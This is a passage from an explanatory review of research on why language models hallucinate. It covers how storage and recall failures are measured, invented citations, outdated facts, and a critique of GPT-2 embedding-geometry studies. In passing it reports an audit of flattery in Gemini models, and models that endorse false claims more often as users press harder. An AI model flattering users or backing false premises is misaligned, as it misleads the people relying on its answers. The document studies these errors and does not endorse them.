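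Net scores have also risen. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By late 2026, Carbon had scored 54 on a version of the test that left out questions that had become too easy. Better knowledge and more willingness to decline to answer could both have contributed.

### Searching the training data

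A wrong answer on Omniscience could result from missing knowledge in any of the four senses. Checking whether the training data contained the fact can help narrow down the cause. *HALoGEN* (2025) does this on a large scale, using 150,000 responses from 14 models. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), the benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine domains, including programming, scientific attribution and summarization. Automatic checkers split each response into small factual claims and verify each one.

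*HALoGEN* sorts the errors into three types:

- **Type A:** the model seems to have recalled the training data incorrectly, because the data had the fact right.
- **Type B:** the training data contained incorrect information, and the model repeated it.
- **Type C:** the model fabricated the claim, with no apparent basis in the data.

Type C is the closest match to a fact that was never in the training data. Type B isn't a gap in the same sense, because the model stored something false. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and treat it as a separate source of error.

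Type A is the most ambiguous. If a newsletter in the training data gave Tarnley's date as 1924 and the model writes 1911, the model may never have stored the date, stored it and failed to recall it, or recalled it under slightly different wording. Searching the training data can't show which of these happened.

The method also needs access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Even with access, finding "Tarnley" and "1924" on the same page doesn't prove that the page gives 1924 as the opening date. *HALoGEN* acknowledges that its scores are only as reliable as its automatic checkers and that tracing errors to training data also has limits.

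### Empty shelves or lost keys

Calderon and colleagues took a different approach that works on closed models. They tested what models could reproduce from Wikipedia, which almost every developer trains on. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact, four test whether it can recall it, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

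One of the facts is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The first storage task gives the model the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asks for a continuation. The second adds a question about the bassist to the same text. The recall questions don't include the article. Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two reverse the relation by naming Paterson and asking for the band.

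The model answers each question eight times at temperature 1. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the answers. The grade of a question *q* is the share of correct responses among those that are clearly right or wrong:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A model *encodes* a fact *f* if it passes at least one of the two storage tasks, and *knows* it if it passes all four recall questions. Passing means a grade above 0.5:

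$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The researchers tested recall with and without thinking, meaning intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. They tested storage only without it, so that a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
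|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The team tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, collecting about 4.5 million responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34%. With thinking, they still failed on 11% to 12%. For these models and these facts, failed recall was more common than missing knowledge.

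Small models are missing far more facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Recall failures became more common in larger versions, peaking at 40% without thinking, because a model can only fail to recall a fact it has stored.

Errors on obscure facts were also mostly failures of recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed this kind of weakness to models not having stored the facts.

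The direction of the question also mattered. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, the reverse questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers conclude that models store the link in both directions but can't always produce it in reverse. That may be right, but multiple choice also lets a model rule out bad options. In the Love and Money example, one of the four options for the reverse question is Friends Again, which already appears in the question as the musicians' previous band.

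### What thinking recovers

In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't encoded, or 5% to 20% according to another part of the paper.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts. For example, a model that knows Oasis formed in Manchester, and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands, could guess where Oasis first played. Or thinking might help the model recall the stored fact directly.

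More variety would produce at least one right answer to more questions, but it wouldn't make a model right more consistently. The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models did become more consistent, so variety can't be the main explanation. The Gemma 3 models weren't trained to think and were only prompted to reason step by step. Most of them instead gave at least one correct answer to more questions but answered fewer reliably.

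Inference is harder to rule out. The researchers think it is less likely because each fact takes only one step to state, and because thinking helped so much more with encoded facts. They admit that a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

The comparison between encoded and other facts is also uneven because thinking may have fewer answers to fix when a fact is encoded. A model that has encoded a fact may miss only one of the four recall questions. An appendix reports that 40% to 50% of the failures in larger models involved only the reverse questions. A model that never encoded the fact probably misses most or all of the four. Some of the difference between the two recovery rates would therefore appear even if thinking helped equally with every question.

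### How much the definitions decide

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two storage tasks, but as known only if it passes all four recall questions. This difference alone makes the study more likely to find recall failures. A model that passed each question independently with a probability of 0.9, whether or not the question included the article, would pass at least one storage task for 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1² = 0.99) but all four recall questions for only 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). By the study's criteria, it would have stored almost everything and been unable to recall a third of it, even though its storage and recall were equally good by construction.

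Real results aren't independent, because a model that gets one question about a fact right will probably get the others right too. The example therefore exaggerates the effect. Calderon and colleagues chose the asymmetry on purpose. They argue that one reproduction is enough to show that a fact is stored, but that robust knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction.

By a rough check, GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded when only the two direct questions are counted, and on at least 26% when the reverse questions are included. The lower figure is preferable for anyone who thinks a person can know who a band's bassist is without being able to name the band from the bassist. Both figures are much larger than the 2% to 5% of facts that the leading models hadn't encoded, so the main finding still holds for these facts, but the size of the recall problem depends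 a lot on the definition.

Changing the passing threshold makes less difference. At 0.99, which requires every gradable response to be correct, the leading models still encoded nearly all of the facts, so lucky completions are unlikely to explain the 95% to 98%. The passages, typically about 100 words long, might still give away some answers, because the language model that screened out facts that looked guessable may have missed a few.

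The choice of Wikipedia is a bigger limitation, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and other websites copy and paraphrase it, so even its least visited pages are probably better represented in training data than a parish newsletter or a company manual. Kalai and colleagues study much rarer facts, such as a birthday that appears in a single obituary or nowhere at all. Their result is therefore compatible with nearly complete encoding of Wikipedia. If Tarnley has a Wikipedia article, a leading model has probably stored its opening date and may just fail to recall it. WikiProfile provides no estimate of whether a model has stored a date that appeared only in the newsletter.

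## Errors that fit two categories or none

Weak context is a property of the prompt, a coverage gap is a property of the model's weights, and misrouting happens while the model generates its answer, so an error can have more than one of these causes. Some errors don't clearly have any of them.

### A decision procedure

Two tests are enough to give every unsupported answer a single label:

1. **Librarian test:** Would a well-informed reader of the prompt know what answer the user wants? If not, the label is weak context.
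2. **Recovery test:** Does the model give that answer when someone rewords the question, or when the prompt contains the passage where the fact originally appeared, cut off just before the fact? If so, the label is misrouting.
3. If neither test explains the error, the label is coverage gap.

Each error gets exactly one label only because the procedure stops at the first match and defaults to coverage gap when nothing matches. Suppose a user asks when "the museum" opened, meaning Tarnley, and the model never learned Tarnley's date. Under the librarian test, this error is weak context, but it would be a coverage gap if the recovery test came first. Both causes are real, so the model needs both the museum's name and a source for the date. Starting with the librarian test is more practical because the recovery test needs a target answer, which an unclear prompt doesn't provide.

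In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar recovery test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They reworded trivia questions in up to 30 ways without adding hints, and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a *semantic illusion* if any attempt produces the right answer. If none does, the error is a *confabulation*, unless the model expresses uncertainty at least once. With ten rewordings, 62% of errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were uncertain.

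More attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the 36% figure for confabulations is an upper limit. The labels changed little after about ten rewordings. Still, one right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Gemma answered the median semantic illusion correctly on only 17% of the 30 rewordings, and Llama on 13%. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each attempt has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. A stricter test would require the right answer on most attempts.

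This is how the procedure handles eight difficult cases:

| Error | Label | Does the order of the tests matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact that the model can't recall | Misrouting | No |
| False premise in the question | Misrouting or coverage gap | Only if the question seems to have no right answer |
| Fact that changed after training | Usually coverage gap | Only if it is unclear which date the user means |
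| Misconception learned in training | Coverage gap or misrouting | No |
| Invented citation | Varies within one citation | Yes, if many papers would satisfy the request |
| Early mistake that the model defends | Misrouting for the later errors | No, if the user's question is clear |
| Calculation error | Misrouting or coverage gap | No |
| Unlucky sample | Misrouting | No |

### Stored facts and false premises

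The recovery test includes the original passage, so a recall failure counts as misrouting. Kim and colleagues allow no added context, so they would call the same error a confabulation. Like HK-, that label covers both facts the model lacks and facts it has stored but cannot recall. Whether added context is allowed changes the label for many errors, because the leading models in the WikiProfile study failed to recall far more facts than they failed to store.

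A model may accept a question's false premise, as when a user asks "Why did the Tarnley Museum close in 1931?" about a museum that never closed. The context is adequate, because a librarian would know that the right reply is to correct the user. Asking the model neutrally whether the museum ever closed can show which type of error it made. If it correctly answers no, its original error was misrouting. If it doesn't know, the error was a coverage gap.

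In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six models on about 13,000 claims, many of them false. They presented each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning turned on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. These averages include the neutral questions, so a false premise in the prompt can't have caused all of the failures.

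Agreement with false claims rose as the wording got stronger, and with the strongest demands the failure rate was 37% to 70%. The claims stayed the same, so missing knowledge can't explain the rise. Misrouting can explain it, but some of the models may just have been following an instruction to write in support of the claim. The tests date from December 2025, and newer models may do better. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models already handled obvious false premises easily.

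### Outdated facts

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes two examples from Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training data ends in September 2022. In one, the researchers asked who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, and the model named Tom Wolf, who still held the office when the data ended. The model couldn't have learned that Josh Shapiro later took office, so this is a coverage gap. Like the Tokyo Olympics answer, it isn't a hallucination under the HalluLens definitions.

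The model also named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The data again lacks the correct answer, Luis Enrique, because it ends before he took over. But Tuchel had left in 2020, so the model didn't give even the most recent coach in its data. This error may combine a coverage gap with misrouting.

Sometimes a model gives an outdated fact even though the newer one is in its weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found such conflicts at rates of 4% to 10% in four open-weight models. The researchers then took internal activity from a run with a time cue in the prompt and copied it into an ordinary run. This changed the outdated answer in 72% to 85% of cases, which is good evidence of misrouting.

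It can also be hard to tell whether a fact changed after training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff date, possibly because developers added information at different stages of training. Adding a newer document to the prompt does not always correct the answer. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found outdated medical information in all eight models it tested, and notes that models can reject current information in the prompt and rely on what they have stored.

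### Learned misconceptions

If every web page about Tarnley gave 1911, the model would fail the recovery test and the error would count as a coverage gap. That label is odd because the model has learned exactly what its sources contained. If half the pages gave 1924, some wordings of the question would probably produce that date, and the error would count as misrouting.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favor the truth when their training data contradicts itself. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score compares the probability of the correct solution with that of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce:

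$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50%. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the model scored 49%, and smaller models also showed no preference for the truth. With a different consistent false rule, the truth was preferred 56% to 44%, so consistent errors don't always eliminate the preference for the truth.

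This suggests that training won't reliably remove a consistent misconception that is as common as the truth. But the experiment used small models and artificial problems, and real misconceptions may conflict with many other things a model has learned. TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark for common misconceptions, covers more realistic cases, but Bang and colleagues found that it is saturated and contains some incorrect reference answers.

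### Invented citations

A request for "five recent papers" on a topic is clear, but it has many acceptable answers, so the recovery test has no single correct answer to check for. Once the model has named a paper, the test is easier to apply to one citation field at a time.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. The prompt allowed the model to leave uncertain fields blank, so it could have avoided many of these errors even where it lacked the knowledge.

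One reference had the right authors for a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, but the model added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title and gave the year as 2023 instead of 2020. Niimi attributes the title to interference between similar papers, which would be misrouting. The wrong year looks more like a coverage gap. Among the partly wrong references, the more famous papers had more accurate titles and first authors but not more accurate years. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a plausible year for the topic. Testing these explanations would require asking the model for each field again in different words.

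Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten models against scholarly databases and classified between 11% (GPT-5-mini) and 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of each model's citations as hallucinated. These rates are probably a little high, because a follow-up check found that 8 of 75 citations classified as hallucinated were real. Requests for recent work produced more hallucinated citations than requests for foundational work (74% against 55%), as one would expect if the models had seen fewer mentions of recent papers.

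No model gave formal citations without being asked, and Naser concludes that the prompt induces the fabrication. But this doesn't mean the cause is weak context. A request for sources is clear, and a model can't invent a citation if it cites nothing.

### Mistakes that the model defends

One response can need several labels. Suppose a model wrongly writes that Tarnley opened in 1911, then invents a founder who fits that date. If it names the real founder in a new conversation, the invented founder is a misrouting error, but the wrong date may have a different cause.

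Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often false claims follow each other in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model. The title is misleading, because the larger model was more accurate after both kinds of claim. After a supported claim, the rate of unsupported claims was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. The ratios imply rates of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

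Neighboring claims often concern the same obscure subject, so some errors would cluster even if none caused another. Chakrabarti therefore used a stronger model to adjust the probabilities of the next tokens after a mistake. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% across six models. Many of the later errors were clearly avoidable, but the stronger model may also have supplied some missing knowledge.

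Sathyanathan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they read 240 responses that supported false claims. The model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning in 57% of them. In 82% of those uncertain cases, it made small errors while gathering evidence and then built on them.

### Calculation errors and unlucky samples

Suppose a model miscounts the years between the openings of Fellgate and Tarnley. The error counts as misrouting if the model gets the right answer, 13, when told to work step by step, and as a coverage gap if it never gets 13, even though a calculator would help more than a document. Such errors may be fairly common, since Cossio's survey cites an estimate that logical errors make up 19% of hallucinations.

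At a high temperature, a model may output 1911 even though it gives the correct year, 1924, the highest probability. The error comes from random sampling, but it would be labeled misrouting because asking again will often produce 1924. It would be better to add a separate label, sampling error, and test for it first by running the same prompt with greedy decoding.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, recommend lowering the temperature or taking the most common of several answers. Neither will help if the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability. The model can also defend a wrong answer that it first produced by chance during sampling.

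### Degrees or types?

These cases support treating the categories as contributing causes that come in degrees. Suppose a user asks about "the museum", meaning Tarnley, and the model writes about Tarnley 50% of the time. If it gets Tarnley's opening date right in 60% of those cases, the user gets the right date 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6), ignoring other museums that opened in the same year.

| Change to the prompt | Chance of the right date |
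|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Name Tarnley | 60% |
| Add a reliable list of every museum's date | 50% |
| Do both | 100% |

Naming Tarnley adds 30 percentage points without the list and 50 with it, so there is no single correct way to calculate how much of the error comes from the vague prompt and how much from the unreliable knowledge.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* also favors a shared explanation, attributing errors involving false premises, repeated mistakes and outdated training data to learned associations that favor the wrong answer. Korun's definitions suggest a scale too, because they distinguish weak context from misrouting partly by the strength of the context signal.

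The best argument for keeping the types separate is that they need different remedies. Pesaranghader and Li point out that retraining is an inefficient way to fix outdated facts when the model could look up current ones. Kim and colleagues tested seven detection and correction methods that use uncertainty. These methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and 4% of the confabulations they flagged. Methods that added outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

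Part of this difference follows from the definitions, as it did with HK+ and HK- errors. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, but their task was still easier for answers the model sometimes gets right. Outside knowledge also corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations, which is surprising if confabulations are the errors that most need it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't contain the missing fact.

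The types are still useful for deciding what to try first. Rewording a question usually takes less work than building a search system, yet most of the papers in Kim and colleagues' review that called for outside knowledge hadn't tested whether rewording was enough. A developer can keep the three labels, give an error more than one when necessary, and record how much each remedy helps.

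## Testing the three types in the geometry of GPT-2

The tests described so far require querying the model again to find the cause of an error. In three papers from early 2026, Korun tries to identify the cause from a single response. Korun hypothesizes that each type of error puts the generated words in a characteristic position among the model's embeddings or hidden states. If this worked, a program could label errors while the model was still writing.

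Korun worked on a desktop computer without a graphics card, so the models are small. The survey paper measures the embeddings of 11 models. The induction paper reports an attempt to provoke each type of error in GPT-2-small, and the whitening paper repeats that test with more prompts and rescaled hidden states.

### Clusters, norms and similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that marks a point in space, and words with related meanings tend to lie near each other. In the survey, Korun sorts each model's whole-word tokens (30,932 in GPT-2) into 40 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. It starts with 40 provisional centers, assigns every word to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its words, and repeats these two steps. The final center of cluster *c* is its centroid, written *μ<sub>c</sub>*.

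The norm of a vector *v* is its length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite):

$$\|v\| = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2} \qquad\qquad \text{sim}(v,\mu_c) = \frac{v\cdot\mu_c}{\|v\|\,\|\mu_c\|}$$

Korun builds two more measures from these similarities. Peak alignment, or max_sim, is the similarity to the best-matching centroid. Soft membership, *H*(*v*), is the average similarity to the five best-matching centroids:

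$$\text{max\_sim}(v) = \max_c\,\text{sim}(v,\mu_c) \qquad\qquad H(v) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top 5}} \text{sim}(v,\mu_c)$$

The table below lists the predicted signature of each type of error. Most of it comes from the survey, and the ordering on max_sim comes from the whitening paper.

| Type | *H*(*v*) | max_sim | Norm | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: center-drift (weak context) | Low | Intermediate | Low | Many common words |
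| 2: wrong-well convergence (misrouting) | High | Highest | No prediction | Abrupt jumps between clusters |
| 3: coverage gap | Low | Lowest | No prediction | Widely varying local similarity |

The intuition is that a model without guidance drifts toward generic words near the middle of the space, a misrouted model settles firmly in the wrong cluster, and a model that lacks the needed knowledge ends up in a region with no clusters.

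A problem with the signature for misrouting is that a correct, specific answer should also lie close to a cluster. The tokens for 1911 and 1924 probably have similar embeddings because both are years, so a high max_sim can't show that a museum's date is wrong. Jumps between clusters might help, but neither later paper tests them systematically. The experiments also have no comparison group of prompts that GPT-2 completes correctly.

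### The survey of 11 models

The survey covers two sizes of GPT-2 and nine encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Encoders mainly turn text into vectors for other programs to use, and don't normally continue text. Korun looked only at the models' fixed ("static") token embeddings and generated no text for this paper.

One of the survey's main results is that words were closer to their own centroid than to the others in all 11 models. The measure, called cluster cohesion, is calculated for each cluster from a sample *S<sub>c</sub>* of up to 300 of its words, where *k* is the number of clusters:

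$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{v\in S_c}\left[\text{sim}(v,\mu_c) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq c}\text{sim}(v,\mu_j)\right]$$

Across the models, a word's average similarity was 0.50 to the centroid of its own cluster and 0.29 to the other centroids. Korun concludes that the clusters are real and not artifacts of k-means.

The test can't establish that, because k-means puts each word in the cluster whose center is closest. Suppose points are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, with no groups, and k-means splits them into two clusters centered on 25 and 75. The points are on average 12.5 from their own center and 50 from the other. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) warns that an algorithm can always cluster data, even when no real groups exist, and that later tests may just rediscover the clustering. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) shows that, for this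 reason, ordinary tests for differences between k-means clusters produce too many false positives.

A high enough value of β could be evidence of real clusters, but the survey reports no comparison with structureless data. An alternative measure, based on how similar a cluster's words are to each other, was weaker and often not significant. Korun attributes this to the clusters being organized around their centroids but diffuse, partly because they contain opposites such as "hot" and "cold". However, k-means would produce roughly the same kind of clusters from data with little structure.

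The other main result is a "radial information gradient" in nine of the 11 models. Korun measures how informative a word is by its rarity, *I* = −log₂ *f*, where *f* is the word's frequency, so a word that makes up one in every 1,024 words has 10 bits. Korun then groups words by norm, plots the average bits in each group, and tests whether a curve fits the plot significantly better than a straight line.

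So the test checks for curvature, and a model with a strong straight-line gradient can fail it. R² below is the share of variation each fit explains.

| Model | R², straight line | R², curve | *p*-value for curvature | Counted as a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.953 | 0.984 | under 0.001 | Yes |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.063 | 0.359 | 0.003 | Yes |
| ALBERT-base | 0.805 | 0.822 | 0.126 | No |
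| MiniLM-L6 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.070 | No |

MiniLM is counted as a failure, even though a linear fit predicts rarity from norm almost perfectly. RoBERTa-large passes with norms that are only weakly related to rarity. Korun attributes that pass to the large sample, but the test uses groups of words rather than single words, and there were only about 26 groups, judging by the reported figures.

Korun predicts that ALBERT and MiniLM are especially prone to center-drift because they have lost radial structure, but MiniLM does not appear to have lost it. The survey also finds that opposites are spread widely within their clusters in all 11 models, but this is even further from a measurement of hallucination. Korun describes the three findings as geometric prerequisites, which is fair because a model could have all of them whether or not its errors come in three types.

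### Provoking each type of error

The induction paper is the first test of the three types. Korun wrote 15 prompts for each type and had GPT-2-small continue each one for up to 60 tokens, sampling at temperature 1. Korun repeated this with 20 random seeds, which change the sampled words but not the prompts.

Weak-context prompts were short openings such as "It is". Misrouting prompts used words with several meanings, as in "The bank announced record levels of". Coverage-gap prompts combined rare or invented terms, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene".

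Korun measured the output in two ways. The static analysis uses the fixed embedding of each generated token, so it reflects only which tokens GPT-2 chose. The contextual analysis uses the last layer's hidden state at each step.

To compare two types, Korun averages over the tokens from each prompt, giving 15 numbers per type, and applies the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all 30 numbers and checks whether one type tends to rank higher. The effect size *r* is the chance that a random prompt of one type scores above a random prompt of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. An *r* of 0.61 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8. Comparing three pairs of types makes a false positive more likely, so Korun applies the Holm correction. To count as significant, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05.

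Coverage-gap prompts differed from the other two types in static norm. The difference from misrouting prompts was significant in 18 of 20 runs, and in 14 after correction, with a median *r* of 0.61. The difference from weak-context prompts was still significant after correction in 11 runs.

The contextual results were much weaker. Hidden states after coverage-gap prompts had the lowest average norm in 19 of 20 runs, at 237.3 compared with 243.6 for misrouting and 245.8 for weak context. But the difference was significant in only four runs, and in only two after correction. Weak-context and misrouting prompts didn't separate by any measure in either analysis, and at most three of 20 runs showed a significant difference between them.

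Korun treats the lower contextual norm as a sign of reduced internal confidence. The paper doesn't check this against the probabilities GPT-2 gave to its words, which would measure confidence more directly. The signs of the reported effects also imply that coverage-gap text had higher norms in the static analysis, so a single explanation based on confidence doesn't fit both results.

Neither result matches the survey's predictions, which were low max_sim for coverage gaps and a low norm for weak context. In the experiment, coverage gaps separated by norm, and weak-context prompts had the highest average contextual norm of the three types. Korun made the predictions for static embeddings, so the contextual norms neither support nor strictly refute them.

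### Sixty tokens from one prompt

The induction paper's most useful finding is that counting each token as a separate observation produces far more "significant" differences than counting each prompt as one. Each type has 15 prompts of 60 tokens, so the first method counts about 900 observations per type and the second counts 15.

The first test is wrong because tokens from the same passage resemble each other. If a passage is about crocodile feed, most of its 60 tokens are too. Counting repeated measurements as independent cases is called pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of taking blood from each rat in the morning and the afternoon, which doubles the number of samples, but the sample size is still the number of rats.

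A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, estimates the size of the problem:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(n-1)$$

Here *n* is the number of measurements per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of measurements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent measurements. With 60 tokens per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 6.9, so 900 tokens are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. That number falls to about 30 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 15 with perfect correlation.

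In Korun's contextual analysis, tests on tokens reached significance 4 to 16 times as often as tests on prompts. The difference was largest when comparing max_sim between misrouting and coverage gaps, where 16 of 20 runs were significant by token and only one by prompt. The factor of 4 to 16 applies to the rate of significant results, although the paper's conclusion describes it as inflation of the effects themselves. It would be different with other prompts or longer passages.

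Studies of much larger models have the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. Its own later check found that they were equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, which makes the published error margins about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects kept their direction in a corrected analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that adjust for such clustering, which is an alternative to averaging.

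Averaging by prompt accounts for the dependence between tokens, but not between runs with different seeds. All 20 runs use the same prompts, so they aren't 20 independent experiments. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all its outputs as one unit, because they share the prompt's topic and difficulty. If one group of prompts happens to lead to more technical vocabulary, it will do so with nearly every seed. "Same direction in 19 of 20 runs" therefore shows that the result is stable for those prompts, but gives little evidence about other prompts of the same type.

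Korun estimated that 30 prompts per type would be enough to detect the contextual norm effect at least 80% of the time. A standard power formula gives about 67 per type. The whitening paper later used 30, and the effect remained significant after correction in only four of 20 runs.

### Whitening the hidden states

GPT-2's hidden states all point in nearly the same direction. In the contextual analysis, max_sim was typically above 0.99, and the types differed only in the fourth decimal place. Korun infers from this that missing knowledge doesn't cause a large departure from normal in GPT-2. But cosine similarity is a poor way to detect such a departure here, because a large component that all hidden states share will dominate it.

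The whitening paper removes the shared component and puts the remaining directions on the same scale. Korun first collected about 2,400 hidden states from 40 varied prompts to represent ordinary text. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these states vary, from most to least. Out of 768 directions, the first 16 account for 98% of the variance. The transformation for a hidden state *h* is

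$$w = (h-\mu)W, \qquad W_{:,i} = \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\epsilon}}$$

where μ is the average hidden state, *v<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th direction and λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance along it. Subtracting μ removes what all the states have in common. Dividing by the square root of λ<sub>i</sub> gives each direction the same spread, so a small movement in a quiet direction counts as much as a large one in a noisy direction. The constant ε (0.00001) prevents division by numbers near zero. Korun kept the first 256 directions, found 40 new clusters in the whitened space, and doubled the number of prompts to 30 per type.

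These are the results for max_sim:

| Comparison | Significant runs | After correction | Median *r* | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting above coverage gap | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.31 | 20 of 20 |
| Misrouting above weak context | 7 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.21 | 17 of 20 |
| Weak context above coverage gap | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.15 | 18 of 20 |

The averages were in the predicted order, with 0.180 for misrouting, 0.172 for weak context and 0.168 for coverage gaps, but the differences are small. An *r* of 0.31 is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.66, and an *r* of 0.21 to about 0.61. Korun concedes that a skeptic could call the best result marginal, but points out that it had the same direction in every run and was stronger by prompt than by token. The stronger result by prompt rules out ordinary token inflation, but the consistent direction is limited evidence because all the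 runs share their prompts.

Korun argues that coverage gaps are easy to detect, while weak context and misrouting are hard to tell apart. The whitened averages don't fit this very well. Weak context is closer to coverage gaps (a difference of 0.004) than to misrouting (0.008), and weak context and coverage gaps separated in only one run. Korun still recommends max_sim as the primary detector in a system that distinguishes coverage gaps from everything else. Raw norm, the recommended backup, separated weak context from coverage gaps in four of 20 runs after correction.

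A classifier that assigns tokens to types using fixed thresholds did badly throughout. On average, it put 29% of tokens in the intended type with static embeddings and 11% after whitening. Guessing among three types would score 33%, which is only a rough baseline because tokens can also fall outside all three zones, but 11% is too low to be of practical use. Korun attributes the poor results to thresholds designed for static embeddings.

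### The result that disappeared

When Korun used only 15 prompts per type, the best whitened result came from a different measure, the entropy of cluster membership. After correction, it separated weak context from coverage gaps in 13 of 20 runs and misrouted context from coverage gaps in six. Each difference had the same direction in all 20 runs. With 30 prompts per type, the count of 13 fell to one and the count of six fell to zero.

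Korun reports this as a false positive. The original 15 prompts in each group happened to differ in a way unrelated to the types, and every seed reproduced the difference, which shows why repeated seeds can't replace new prompts.

The new prompts were more varied, but some of the coverage-gap additions also contain contradictions, such as "According to the well-established proof that pi is rational". That false premise could produce misrouting if the model has learned that pi is irrational, so the change in the kind of prompt may have contributed to the collapse.

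The surviving max_sim result also calls for caution. Korun presents max_sim as the theoretically correct measure, and the survey included it in the signature for misrouting. But the paper was originally framed around the entropy result, and max_sim became the main result after entropy failed. The Holm correction covers the three comparisons within each measure but doesn't account for trying several measures. A new set of prompts, with max_sim chosen in advance, would be a much better test.

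### What the prompts provoked

Korun didn't label the outputs, so every continuation of a misrouting prompt counts as misrouting, whatever GPT-2 wrote. The induction paper acknowledges in its limitations that the experiment controls the conditions but provides no independent evidence of the resulting errors.

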